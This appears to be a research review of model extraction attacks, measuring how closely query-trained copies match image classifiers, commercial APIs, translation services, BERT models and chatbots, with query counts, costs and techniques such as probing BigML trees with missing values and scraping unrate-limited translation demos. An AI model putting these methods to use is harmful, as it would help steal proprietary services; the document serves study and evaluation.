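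| IMDB | Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | One network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | Five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | One network | — | — | Below 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Five networks | — | — | 86% at best |

The surrogate of the single ImageNet network was slightly more accurate than its target, but it gave a different answer for one image in seven. Some of the agreement also came from sources other than copying. Stanton and colleagues trained other surrogates on the answers of another, independently trained target. On CIFAR-100, these surrogates often agreed with the original target nearly as well as those trained on the original target's answers.

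The researchers then tested possible causes one at a time. Doubling the depth of the surrogate raised fidelity by only 2 to 3 points, so a lack of capacity was not the main problem. A different family of networks, VGG, gave similar results.

The choice of images mattered somewhat more. The researchers split the CIFAR-100 training images in half, trained a target on one half, and then compared surrogates trained on its answers to each half. Surrogates trained on the half the target had never seen had higher fidelity but lower accuracy. Even with both halves, the best fidelity was only about 85 percent.

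Stanton and colleagues identify optimisation, the search for weights that fit the answers, as a main reason trained copies stop short. They trained a small network to match another of the same design. After 300 passes through the training images, the two agreed on only 78.95 percent even of those images. After 5,000 passes, far more than is usual, they agreed on 83.3 percent.

To check whether training could find a perfect copy at all, they started the surrogate somewhere between random weights θᵣ and the target's final weights θₜ:

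θₛ = λθₜ + (1 − λ)θᵣ.

With λ at 0.25 or below, training settled on weights that matched the target poorly. At 0.375, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent. Training could therefore reach a near-perfect copy, but only from a starting point that requires access to the target's weights. Starting from the target's initial weights did not help. Those surrogates had a test fidelity of 77.1 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for surrogates that started from random weights.

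Optimisation alone cannot explain the remaining disagreement. A larger surrogate network matched its target almost perfectly on ordinary CIFAR-100 training images, but still agreed with it on fewer than 80 percent of test images. The target's answers on the training images did not determine its answers on other images. Adding 50,000 generated images raised agreement on the test set, but lowered it to 95 percent on the enlarged training set. More answers give the surrogate more information about the target, but they are also harder to fit all at once.

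### Later tests of distillation

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, reported that a surrogate eventually matches its target's test accuracy if both always see identical versions of each image and training lasts much longer than usual. This seems to contradict the results above, but they did not show that the two models' individual answers match. Stanton and colleagues had also tried identical inputs and longer training, which made surrogates more accurate but left large differences from the target.

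A much larger set of experiments supports the view that surrogates learn less from a target than their accuracy suggests. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained 4,189 models on image, audio and text tasks and compared each surrogate with two controls. The first control started from the target's initial weights but trained on examples in a different order, without the target's answers. The second trained like the surrogate, but on equal probabilities for every class instead of the target's answers, so it received no information about the target.

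The second control often had the highest accuracy, so a gain in accuracy from distillation is weak evidence that the surrogate has learned anything specific to the target. Softer training labels can raise accuracy by themselves. The surrogates sometimes agreed with the target more than the controls did, but the difference was often small and varied between tasks.

Where the difference was substantial, it was usually larger on the target's mistakes than on its correct answers. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety problem, because distillation may spread a model's errors. Part of the pattern may arise because agreement on mistakes starts lower and has more room to rise. If a control already agrees with 98 percent of the target's correct answers and 40 percent of its mistakes, a surrogate can improve on it by at most 2 points on the correct answers but by up to 60 on the mistakes.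 These surrogates also trained partly on true labels, which a copier often lacks.

The amount of data also affects how much a surrogate gains from its target. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies usually gave both models the same data, whereas they gave the surrogate only a fraction. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, a model trained on true labels reached 35.4 percent accuracy, and one trained on the target's probabilities reached 60.8 percent. Softening the true labels by hand added only 0.4 points, so in this case the target's answers contained useful information. With the full training set, the gain from the target was only 2.1 points. These figures measure accuracy rather than agreement with the target, but they suggest that a target's scores help most when the copier has few images.

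Higher fidelity does not reliably make a better model either. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made language models' reasoning more similar to the target's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this similarity correlated only weakly with performance. A position paper, *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), argues that a retained test score should not be the default evidence that distillation succeeded.

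### Copying at the level of neurons

If the starting point is part of the problem, a copier could try to find a better one using queries. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this, MEBooster, in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*. They first confirmed that ordinary training has a limit, since the ActiveThief attack reached only 94.25 percent fidelity on CIFAR images even with the target's architecture, initial weights, training data and training settings.

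MEBooster adds three steps to an existing attack. It estimates some of the target's weights and uses them to initialize the surrogate, makes every layer of the surrogate five times wider, and finally trains the surrogate further on all the collected answers.

The estimate relies on averages over many queries. Suppose the copier draws inputs x from a known probability density p. For each query, the copier multiplies the target's output F(x) by the gradient of log p(x). The average of these products is

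E[F(x) ⊗ ∇log p(x)] = −E[∇F(x)],

which is minus the average slope of the target's output. For example, if x is a single number from the standard normal distribution, the gradient of log p(x) is −x. If the target computes F(x) = 3x, the average of 3x · (−x) is −3, which reveals the weight 3. In a real network, the average slope is a mixture of the weights of all first-layer neurons, and MEBooster uses a second algorithm to separate them. The estimates are rough. For the Fashion-MNIST network they were 16 percent closer to the true weights than random ones, and for the CIFAR-10 network 6 percent closer.

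A wider layer gives training more chances to match the behavior of each neuron in the target. Xiao and colleagues tested the steps separately with three earlier attacks: ActiveThief, MAZE and DFME (from *Data-Free Model Extraction*). The target networks were about 90 percent accurate on both tasks.

| Task | Attack | Original fidelity | Estimated weights only | Wider layers only | All of MEBooster |
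|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | DFME | 58.63% | 76.42% | 92.66% | 94.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MAZE | 71.47% | 78.02% | 92.53% | 96.50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ActiveThief | 78.07% | 78.84% | 84.50% | 86.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 91.35% | 91.72% | 97.92% | 98.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE | 68.82% | 70.84% | 71.58% | 82.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | ActiveThief | 83.54% | 84.07% | 87.34% | 87.86% |

Two of the three Fashion-MNIST results exceed the 93.4 percent that Jagielski and colleagues reported for the same dataset, at about the same target accuracy, but the conditions differed. DFME and MAZE used 10 million queries on Fashion-MNIST and 50 million on CIFAR-10, which would cost $5,000 and $25,000 at $0.50 per 1,000 queries. They also received the target's full probabilities, and the copier knew the general type of network. Still, the results show that 93.4 percent was not a limit on what a copier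 can learn from queries, although none of the surrogates reached 100 percent.

Most of the improvement came from wider layers, not from the estimated weights. Extra size was not enough by itself. With DFME on CIFAR-10, a surrogate three times as wide as the target reached 97.83 percent, while a deeper one that used more memory reached 82.80 percent. This fits the evidence from Stanton and colleagues that the difficulty is more in finding the right weights than in having enough capacity.

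The best CIFAR-10 surrogate must also have reproduced roughly 90 to 95 percent of the target's errors, because both models were 90.13 percent accurate and they agreed on 98.99 percent of the images. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments with the target's own training images, surrogates reproduced between 21 and 51 percent of the target's errors. MEBooster also made surrogates more useful for attacks. On Fashion-MNIST with MAZE, it raised transferability from 17 to 99 percent.

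The method depends partly on knowing the architecture. With a different kind of surrogate network, fidelity on Fashion-MNIST fell to between 81 and 87 percent, below the earlier limit. On CIFAR-10, where the surrogate came from the same family as the target, DFME still reached 98.82 percent.

### Equally faithful surrogates that contradict each other

Two surrogates that each agree with the target on 95 percent of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 10 percent, if they differ from the target on different inputs. Which people get a different answer from the target's would then depend on which surrogate the copier happened to train.

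In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji examine this using the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is within a small margin ε of a reference model's. They measure disagreement within the set in two ways. For a reference model h₀ and n inputs, discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single alternative h contradicts h₀:

δ = maxₕ (1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

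Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one alternative contradicts h₀:

α = (1/n) Σ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

For example, suppose ten alternatives each differ from the reference model on five people out of 100, and no two differ from it on the same person. Discrepancy is 5 percent, because no single alternative differs from the reference on more than five people. Ambiguity is 50 percent, because half the people would get a different answer from at least one alternative.

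The researchers trained one target on each dataset and copied it using two methods, Knockoff Nets and a simpler attack that trains on the probabilities the target returns. They made the alternative versions of the surrogate using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. For the census data, they tried ten dropout rates from 1 to 10 percent and sampled 5,000 versions at each rate. The next table gives the results for rates up to 3 percent.

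| Prediction from census records | Fidelity | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly above 85% | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| Employed | About 94% or more | 28–65% | 3.8–5% |
| Same home as a year ago | Above 94% | 40–100% | Close to 0 |

With Knockoff Nets, fidelity was above 91 percent on all three tasks. Results were similar for pneumonia detection from chest X-rays. As the dropout rate increased, ambiguity rose from about 30 to over 70 percent, while fidelity stayed close to 96 percent and discrepancy stayed below 4.4 percent. A classifier of financial news sentiment had a fidelity of about 93 percent and an ambiguity of 14 to 32 percent at the lower dropout rates.

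Ambiguity can be high even when any two models in the set agree on almost everyone, because adding an alternative can only raise it or leave it unchanged. With 5,000 alternatives, ambiguity would reach 100 percent if each differed from the surrogate on a different 0.02 percent of people. Something like this probably happened in the task about moving home. Discrepancy is more informative for a copier who will use only one surrogate. The discrepancy on the income task means that replacing the surrogate with a nearly equivalent one could change the answer for up to a tenth of people.

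Even this figure does not measure how much separately trained surrogates differ, because the dropout versions are all variations on a single surrogate, and Baltz and colleagues made only one copy of each target with each method. They argue that their results are conservative because retraining or a different architecture could produce more variety, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not apply the same dropout to the target, which would have shown how much of the ambiguity comes from copying and how much from dropout itself.

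Surrogates with the same fidelity can also differ in how they treat groups of people. Suppose a target decides on loans for 900 white and 100 Black applicants, and two surrogates each refuse 50 applicants it approved but otherwise agree with it, so both have 95 percent fidelity. If one surrogate refuses 45 more white applicants and five more Black applicants than the target, the approval rate drops by 5 percentage points in each group. If all 50 applicants refused by the other are Black, the Black approval rate drops by 50 points and the white rate stays the same.

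Baltz and colleagues looked for such differences between white and Black people in the census data, using several measures. These included statistical parity, which compares how often each group gets a positive prediction, and equal opportunity, which compares how often people in each group who should get a positive prediction do get one. On the income and employment tasks, these gaps varied noticeably among versions of the surrogate, especially with the simpler attack. They varied less on the task about moving home, where the versions rarely contradicted the surrogate. An auditor who studied one of these surrogates instead of the target could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about discrimination, even if the surrogate had high overall fidelity.

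## Tests against commercial services

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers trained the target themselves and ran it on their own computers. Other teams have queried commercial services, where they had to deal with real prices, preprocessing and limits on what the service accepts. Not all of these teams copied a proprietary model. Several platforms let customers upload labelled data, train a model on it and put it online, and in some of the best-known tests the researchers copied a model they had trained this way, so they knew exactly what data it had learned from. Tests on a company's own model, with training data unknown to the copier, are rarer and are better evidence about proprietary models.

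### Models the researchers trained on a platform

Tramèr and colleagues attacked only models in their own accounts. On BigML, where users can charge others for predictions, they trained a decision tree on public German credit records, then used a second account to copy it. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a record, such as whether a loan exceeds some amount, until the record reaches an end point, called a leaf, that determines the answer.

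BigML returned a confidence score with each prediction. Few leaves of the decision tree had the same prediction and score, so the two together usually identified the leaf that a record had reached. The copier could then change one value at a time until the leaf changed, which revealed a threshold in the tree. BigML also accepted records with missing values and returned predictions for them from partway down the tree, so the copier could reconstruct the tree from the top, one test at a time. This top-down method took 1,150 queries and under eleven minutes, and recovered the paths to all 26 leaves exactly.

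On Amazon's platform, the researchers copied logistic regression models by solving equations. By default, Amazon sorted each numeric input into one of several ranges and gave every range its own weight, so the researchers first had to find the edges of the ranges by searching for values at which the output jumped. Amazon also treated missing values as zero, so a query with only one value filled in could isolate a single weight. Copying each of four models took between 278 and 1,485 queries and cost 3 to 15 cents. The copies matched the targets on every input tested.

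*CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) attacked much larger image classifiers on services from five companies. Four of its six targets ran on Microsoft, IBM and Google platforms that train a classifier, such as one for flowers, on labelled images uploaded by the customer, so the researchers presumably supplied the training data. The other two targets, an emotion recogniser from Face++ and a filter for offensive images from Clarifai, were the companies' own fixed models.

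In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) used a network already trained on other images as the surrogate and altered pictures until they lay close to its decision boundary. They then queried the service with those pictures and retrained the surrogate. The paper gives a typical budget of about 3,000 queries and claims "near-perfect performance", but its scores are more modest. The copy of the Face++ model had 81 percent fidelity and 58 percent accuracy, and the other copies had more than 82 percent fidelity and 70 percent accuracy.

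### A high ratio to a low score

Correia-Silva and colleagues copied Microsoft's Azure Emotion API, which assigns an expression to a face. Sending it the 3.4 million unrelated photographs from their benchmark experiments cost $342 and took nearly four days. The tier they paid for required the location of the face in each picture, so they gave the whole image as the location, even when the picture contained no face. For a second copy, sending 65,660 images of posed faces cost $6.57.

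According to the abstract, the copies achieved at least 97.3 percent of the service's performance. But the service was right on only 35.1 percent of the test images, averaged over seven expressions, and the copy made with unrelated photographs was right on 34.1 percent. Random guessing would score about 14 percent. The researchers did not report fidelity, and with accuracies this low it could be anywhere from 0 to 99 percent.

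The benchmark experiment used the same test images and serves as a baseline without queries. A network trained on the posed faces with their true labels reached 82.5 percent accuracy. The copy, trained on the same faces with Azure's labels, reached 35.4 percent. An attacker who wanted to recognise expressions in these images would have done more than twice as well by training on the true labels instead of querying the service.

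In a live test, relative accuracy depends on the dataset the researchers choose, and a service that does badly on that dataset is easy to match. These results therefore don't show that Microsoft's product was poor. Only the company knew how accurate the model was on the kind of pictures it was built for.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried Knockoff Nets on a commercial image-analysis service. They write in the abstract that a "reasonable knockoff" could cost as little as $30, but that figure doesn't show how closely the copy matches the original.

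### One copy, four test sets

Liang and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with fidelity as their main measure. They copied emotion recognisers from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++, and text classifiers from Amazon and Microsoft that label reviews as positive or negative. They queried each service with 80 percent of a public dataset, received the full confidence scores, and tested the surrogate on the remaining 20 percent.

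Fidelity ranged from about 63 to 85 percent for emotions and from 84 to 92 percent for reviews. Microsoft's emotion model was the easiest to copy, at over 80 percent on all three datasets tested, while most results for Amazon and Face++ were between 63 and 74 percent. The companies also used different sets of labels. Amazon's emotion model had eight classes where the datasets had seven, and its text model had a "mixed" label that Microsoft's lacked. Such mismatches lower a service's accuracy against public labels even when its answers are sensible, but they don't affect fidelity in this way because the copy is compared only with the service.

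Fidelity still depends heavily on the reference inputs. The table shows the fidelity of four copies of Amazon's emotion recogniser, each made with images from a different collection of faces. The researchers tested each copy on its own collection and on the others.

| Source of queries | Tested on KDEF | Tested on RAFDB | Tested on EXPW | Tested on FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 77.8% | 33.6% | 37.4% | 33.4% |
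| RAFDB | 59.9% | 63.5% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
| EXPW | 67.4% | 57.4% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| FER+ | 55.2% | 48.3% | 53.1% | 63.2% |

The KDEF copy has the highest score in the table and also the three lowest. It agrees with the service on 78 percent of KDEF pictures, in which people posed with exaggerated expressions, but on only about a third of more ordinary photographs. Testing only on posed pictures would overstate its fidelity. The EXPW copy generalized best, probably because it used the most queries, about 27,000, compared with 12,000 for RAFDB and 3,000 for FER+.

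The same effect appeared with text. A copy of Amazon's model, made with Yelp reviews, agreed with the original on 90.9 percent of other Yelp reviews but only 68.1 percent of IMDB film reviews. For Microsoft's model, the figures were 92.2 and 84.6 percent.

Agreement was also much lower on images altered to fool the surrogate. One copy of Amazon's emotion recogniser agreed with the service on 63.5 percent of ordinary test images but only 22.8 percent of altered ones, so the copy would have been a poor guide for planning an attack.

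### Restrictions and updates

Real services also do not meet some assumptions of benchmark attacks. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Knockoff Nets assumes unlimited queries and a complete list of probabilities returned for each one. Google's emotion service instead returned one of five phrases for each expression, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Liang and colleagues imitated this by rounding the scores from Amazon and Face++ before training. The coarser scores offered little protection, as fidelity to Amazon's model fell by an average of 1.7 points and fidelity to the Face++ model changed by less than a point in either direction. Stricter input checks may matter more for some attacks, since Liang and colleagues say that commercial services reject images of random noise, which some data-free methods start with.

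A company can also replace its model without telling anyone. Liang and colleagues studied this with HAPI, a collection of 1.76 million queries and answers recorded from commercial services between 2020 and 2022. Amazon's text model gave the same label in 2020 and 2021 to only 83.2 percent of the IMDB reviews. A perfect copy of the 2020 model would therefore have had a fidelity of 83.2 percent in 2021. The 2021 and 2022 labels agreed on 99.4 percent of the reviews, so the earlier change was probably a single large update.

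An update can also make a service easier to copy. Microsoft's emotion recogniser changed its answers on about 4 percent of the FER+ images between 2020 and 2021. Its accuracy on the images rose by 3 points, and the fidelity of copies made from its answers rose by 5.9 points. Liang and colleagues suspect that Microsoft had trained the new version on data more like FER+, but nobody outside Microsoft could check. In benchmark experiments, fidelity was also higher when the copier's images were more similar to the target's training data. Liang and colleagues saw no clear sign that any of the companies had strengthened its defences against copying.

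HAPI recorded only the highest confidence score for each answer, so the researchers estimated the rest by dividing the remaining probability equally among the other classes. These estimates make the size of the changes less certain. Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion recogniser over concerns about misuse, so researchers can no longer repeat the tests on it.

### Translation services

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied systems from Google, Bing and Systran. They had each service translate about 4.5 million English sentences into German and trained a standard translation network on the translations. The services returned only text, without probabilities.

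A sentence can have several correct translations, so the researchers used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of words it shares with a reference translation. They tested on news articles and on transcripts of TED talks, which were less like the query sentences.

| Service | News, service | News, copy | TED talks, service | TED talks, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
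| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

The copies scored at most 0.5 BLEU points below the originals on news and 0.9 below on talks. Each copy's score was at least 97 percent of the original's, but this doesn't mean that 97 percent of the sentences were the same or equally good, because BLEU doesn't measure the share of correct translations.

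The queries came from a public collection of translated sentences. If the companies had also trained their systems on it, the copier would have had the target's own training inputs. Wallace and colleagues considered this unlikely because commercial systems are not allowed to use that collection. They also ran a check that few live tests include, comparing each service's scores on the collection's training and test sentences. The scores were about equal, whereas a system trained on the training sentences would probably have scored higher on them.

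To measure fidelity, they calculated BLEU again, using each service's own translations as the reference. The copies scored 65.6 for Google, 67.7 for Bing and 69.0 for Systran. In a separate experiment, two networks trained on identical data with different random choices scored lower against each other, at 62.1. But that experiment used talks translated from German to English, so the gap is only suggestive.

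One published example shows that a copy learned an error particular to its target. When translating an English sentence about a "banal boson" into German, Systran rendered "boson" as "Sohn" (son), and its copy made the same mistake. Google, Bing and their copies all kept "Boson".

The copies also helped find inputs that the real systems mistranslate. Wallace and colleagues changed words in the input to make a copy produce a chosen mistranslation, and 12 to 23 percent of the changes that worked on a copy also worked on the service it imitated. As a control, they trained a network on the human translations from the same collection, without querying any service. Attacks made with this network worked on Google's system 8.8 percent of the time, about half as often as attacks made with the copy. The paper does not give the network's translation score, so it is unclear how much of the copies' quality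 in German came from the queries.

The evidence is better for translation from Nepali to English, where good public training data were scarce. Google's system scored 22.1, the copy 22.0 and the best public system 15.1. If the best a copier could have done without querying Google's system was to match the public one, about 2.1 million queries closed 99 percent of the gap.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that the translations in the German data would cost $12,803 from Google or $6,000 from Bing at official prices. A copier who instead collected them automatically from a free demonstration page would need about 6,200 hours of computer time, which cost roughly $10 on the cheapest rented machines. Many such pages did not limit the number of requests, so the copier could use many machines at once.

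### Live results and benchmark results

The table lists the tests on models whose training data the copier did not know. A dash means that the source does not give the figure.

| Study | Service | Queries | Cost | Reference inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correia-Silva and colleagues | Microsoft, emotions | 3.4 million | $342 | Public face images | 97.3% relative accuracy, from 34.1% and 35.1% |
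| Yu and colleagues | Face++, emotions | About 3,000 | — | Synthesised face images | 81% fidelity |
| Wallace and colleagues | Google, Bing and Systran, English to German | 4.5 million each | $10 to $12,803 | News | BLEU 0.2 to 0.5 below the service |
| Wallace and colleagues | Google, Nepali to English | 2.1 million | — | Public test sentences | BLEU 0.1 below the service |
| Liang and colleagues | Amazon, Microsoft and Face++, emotions | 3,000 to 27,000 | — | Held-out part of the query dataset | 63 to 85% fidelity |
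| Liang and colleagues | Amazon and Microsoft, reviews | — | — | Held-out part of the query dataset | 84 to 92% fidelity |

The fidelity of the emotion copies is well below the best benchmark figures, which exceed 90 percent. Liang and colleagues conclude that their results agree with earlier work, because InverseNet reached 82 percent on CIFAR-10 with 15,000 queries and they reached 84 percent on Microsoft's model with 12,000. But the similar percentages could be a coincidence, because the two experiments used different surrogates and recognising expressions is a different task from classifying CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles.

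Live tests of the same model can be hard to compare. On the Face++ emotion recogniser, Liang and colleagues obtained 74 percent fidelity and 66 percent accuracy using KDEF faces, while Yu and colleagues had earlier obtained 81 percent fidelity and 58 percent accuracy. Liang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they trained their surrogate from scratch and tested it on real photographs, whereas the earlier team used synthesised ones.

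Methods that save queries in benchmarks helped less on the live services. Choosing queries by active learning never improved fidelity to Microsoft's emotion model by more than a point, and on EXPW it always did worse than random choice. MixMatch, the semi-supervised method that Jagielski and colleagues used, added an average of 1.1 to 1.4 points for Microsoft's model and 5.9 for Amazon's. Liang and colleagues say these gains were smaller than Jagielski's partly because Jagielski's target was a one-layer network, but the CIFAR-10 target was far too accurate to be one. A more likely reason is that Jagielski's surrogate had tens of thousands of unlabelled images, whereas Liang's had only as many as it had sent to the service.

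A fair test of the difference a live service makes would copy a home-made target and a commercial one using the same queries, surrogate model and test images. Correia-Silva and colleagues came close to this in their face experiments. Their copy of Microsoft's model had a higher relative accuracy than the copy of their own target. But Microsoft's model classified far fewer of the test images correctly, so its copy had a much lower accuracy to match.

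## Imitating language models: what the percentages measure

Even two translation networks trained on identical data often word the same sentence differently, and a chatbot has far more freedom in what it writes. It can explain how a vaccine works in many good ways, and it will usually give a different explanation each time someone asks. If fidelity required identical replies, as it requires identical labels for photographs, even a very good copy of a chatbot would score close to zero.

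### When the target disagrees with itself

A language model writes one word fragment, or token, at a time, and the service normally draws each one at random according to the probabilities that the model computes. A prompt therefore determines how likely each reply is, but not which reply the customer gets. If the target gives reply y with probability p(y), the chance that two separate runs give the same reply is

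Σ p(y)².

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, which the target gives with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two independent runs of the target match with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so a perfect copy with the target's own weights would agree with it 38 percent of the time. A worse copy that always gives the first reply would agree 50 percent of the time, although it never produces the other two.

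Comparing the probabilities themselves avoids this problem. If the surrogate gives reply y with probability q(y), the distance

½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

is 0 for the perfect copy and 0.5 for the copy that always gives the first reply. But a real prompt has far too many possible replies for anyone to estimate these probabilities by sampling, and services usually withhold the target's own figures. Researchers therefore use other measures:

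- benchmark parity, which compares the accuracy of the two models on questions with checkable answers;
- preference by a judge, where a person or another model reads both replies and rates them;
- overlap, which counts the words or formatting that the surrogate's reply shares with the target's;
- agreement on errors, which is how often the surrogate repeats the target's own wrong answers.

These measures can give conflicting results for a single question. Suppose a treaty took effect in 1952 and the target replies, "The treaty took effect in 1951." A surrogate that answers "1952" scores higher than the target on a benchmark but has not reproduced the target's error. A surrogate that writes "The treaty took effect in 1948" matches the target's wording almost perfectly but gives a different wrong date. A judge who doesn't know the date may prefer whichever reply sounds more confident.

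### Text classifiers and question answerers

The ordinary measures still work for language models that give short, fixed answers. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied four such models. Each was a version of BERT-large, a public language model, that the researchers had trained further for one task. The first classified sentences as positive or negative, and the second classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The third searched a paragraph for the answer to a question, and the fourth answered yes-or-no questions about a paragraph.

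The copier had none of the training data for these tasks. Some surrogates learned from the target's answers to random strings of words. Others learned from its answers to real Wikipedia text. The questions about that text were still nonsense, made by picking words from the paragraph and adding a question mark. In both cases the copier started from the public BERT-large.

For the third task, the researchers scored partial matches using F1, which combines the share of the given answer's words that are in the reference answer (precision, P) with the share of the reference answer's words that are in the given one (recall, R):

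F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the target answers "in March 1977" and the surrogate answers "March 1977", then precision (P) is 1, recall (R) is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The table gives results on real questions and sentences that neither model had trained on.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy, random words | Fidelity, random words | Surrogate accuracy, Wikipedia | Fidelity, Wikipedia |
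|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 80.4% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Finding answers (F1) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 78.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Yes or no | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | — | — | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| Yes or no, more queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | — | — | 72.7% | 84.7% |

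Relative accuracy with Wikipedia queries ranges from 88 to 98 percent. The lower end is less impressive than it looks, because 62.1 percent of the yes-or-no questions had the same answer. A model that always gave that answer would reach 82 percent of the target's accuracy without any queries. The smaller query budget closed 34 percent of the gap between this baseline and the target, and the larger one closed 76 percent.

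In the two-class tasks, two models that are both wrong on an input must give the same answer, so the published figures are enough to calculate how often the surrogate repeats the target's mistakes. The share of inputs on which both models are wrong is (F + 1 − a − b) / 2, where F is fidelity and a and b are the two accuracies. For the positive-or-negative task with Wikipedia queries, this share is 5.2 percent. The target was wrong on 6.9 percent of inputs, so the surrogate repeated about three quarters of its mistakes. Some of these mistakes may be on sentences that any version of BERT would get wrong.

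Krishna and colleagues measured how closely separately trained versions of one target agree, though for question answering. Five versions trained on the same data with different random choices agreed at an average of 90.4 F1 on real questions, 53.0 on the Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. The surrogates agreed with their target less than that on real questions, but more on fresh queries of the kind they were trained on, at 59.2 for Wikipedia and 50.5 for random words. Krishna and colleagues treat these last two figures as a sign of poor functional equivalence, but the figures are quite good by the standard of retraining agreement, because another version of the target would have matched it less closely on such inputs.

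Much of the surrogates' ability came from the public model they started with. When the researchers trained a small network from scratch on Wikipedia queries, it scored only 58.9 F1, compared with 86.1 for a surrogate that started from BERT-large. The small network's size probably didn't cause the low score, because it reached 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to real questions. It reached 79.6 with the true answers, so the target would not have helped a copier who already had those. A surrogate that started from XLNet, a stronger public model than BERT, reached 89.2 with the same Wikipedia queries.

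### "90%" of a chatbot's quality

In 2023 Chiang and colleagues released Vicuna, a chatbot that imitated ChatGPT, and claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the title of their announcement. The percentage is based on scores that GPT-4, another OpenAI model, gave to the chatbots' replies to a small set of questions. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the scores didn't come from an answer key, or fidelity, because a reply could score high without resembling ChatGPT's.

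A ratio of judges' scores also depends on how the judge uses the scale. Suppose a judge gives the target an average of 9 out of 10 and the surrogate 8.1, for a ratio of 90 percent. If the same judge would give 7 to any fluent reply on the right topic, a chatbot that was merely fluent and on topic would already have a ratio of 78 percent. The surrogate has covered 1.1 of the 2 points between that chatbot and the target, or 55 percent.

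Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether such imitations were as good as judges thought. They trained public language models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Most of the data were conversations that users had posted on the web, so the researchers could collect them without querying ChatGPT. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

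About 70 crowd workers compared the surrogates' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 percent of the best surrogate's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This kind of percentage is hard to interpret without the number of ties. If 40 percent of comparisons were ties, the surrogate won 30 percent and lost 30 percent, so the two chatbots were level. If 60 percent were ties, it won 10 percent and lost three times as many.

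Surrogates looked much worse on tests with checkable answers: exam questions, programming problems and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. Those trained on the broad mixture of conversations did no better than the models they started from on any of the three, and sometimes did worse. Training on more conversations did not help, but starting from a larger model did.

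Training on a narrow task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of Natural Questions, and trained surrogates on those alone. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly, which was 31 percent for ChatGPT.

| Data from ChatGPT | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
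| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mixture of conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

The narrow data closed 64 percent of the gap for the larger model and 36 percent for the smaller one, while the broad data widened it. A judge's rating is a poor substitute for this kind of test because all six models could produce answers that sounded equally confident.

### A second reply as the ceiling

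To find out what the raters had liked, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the surrogates' replies resembled ChatGPT's in form. They also had ChatGPT answer each prompt a second time and compared its two replies. The overlap between those replies is a rough upper limit for a surrogate's overlap with ChatGPT, much as retraining agreement is for a classifier.

| Likeness to ChatGPT's reply | Starting model | Surrogate, 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT reply |
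|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Uses a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Shared words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

With a word overlap of 42.5, the surrogate covered 77 percent of the distance between the starting model and ChatGPT, so it was a close copy in form. The score would look poor without the comparison in the last column.

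In one published example, ChatGPT and the surrogate each explain a method in reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward. Both replies open with an overview, list differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's reply is mostly correct, but Gudibande and colleagues call the surrogate's completely inaccurate. Crowd workers without the relevant knowledge could easily miss the errors. GPT-4 showed the same pattern of preferences as the crowd workers, so using a model as the judge did not solve the problem.

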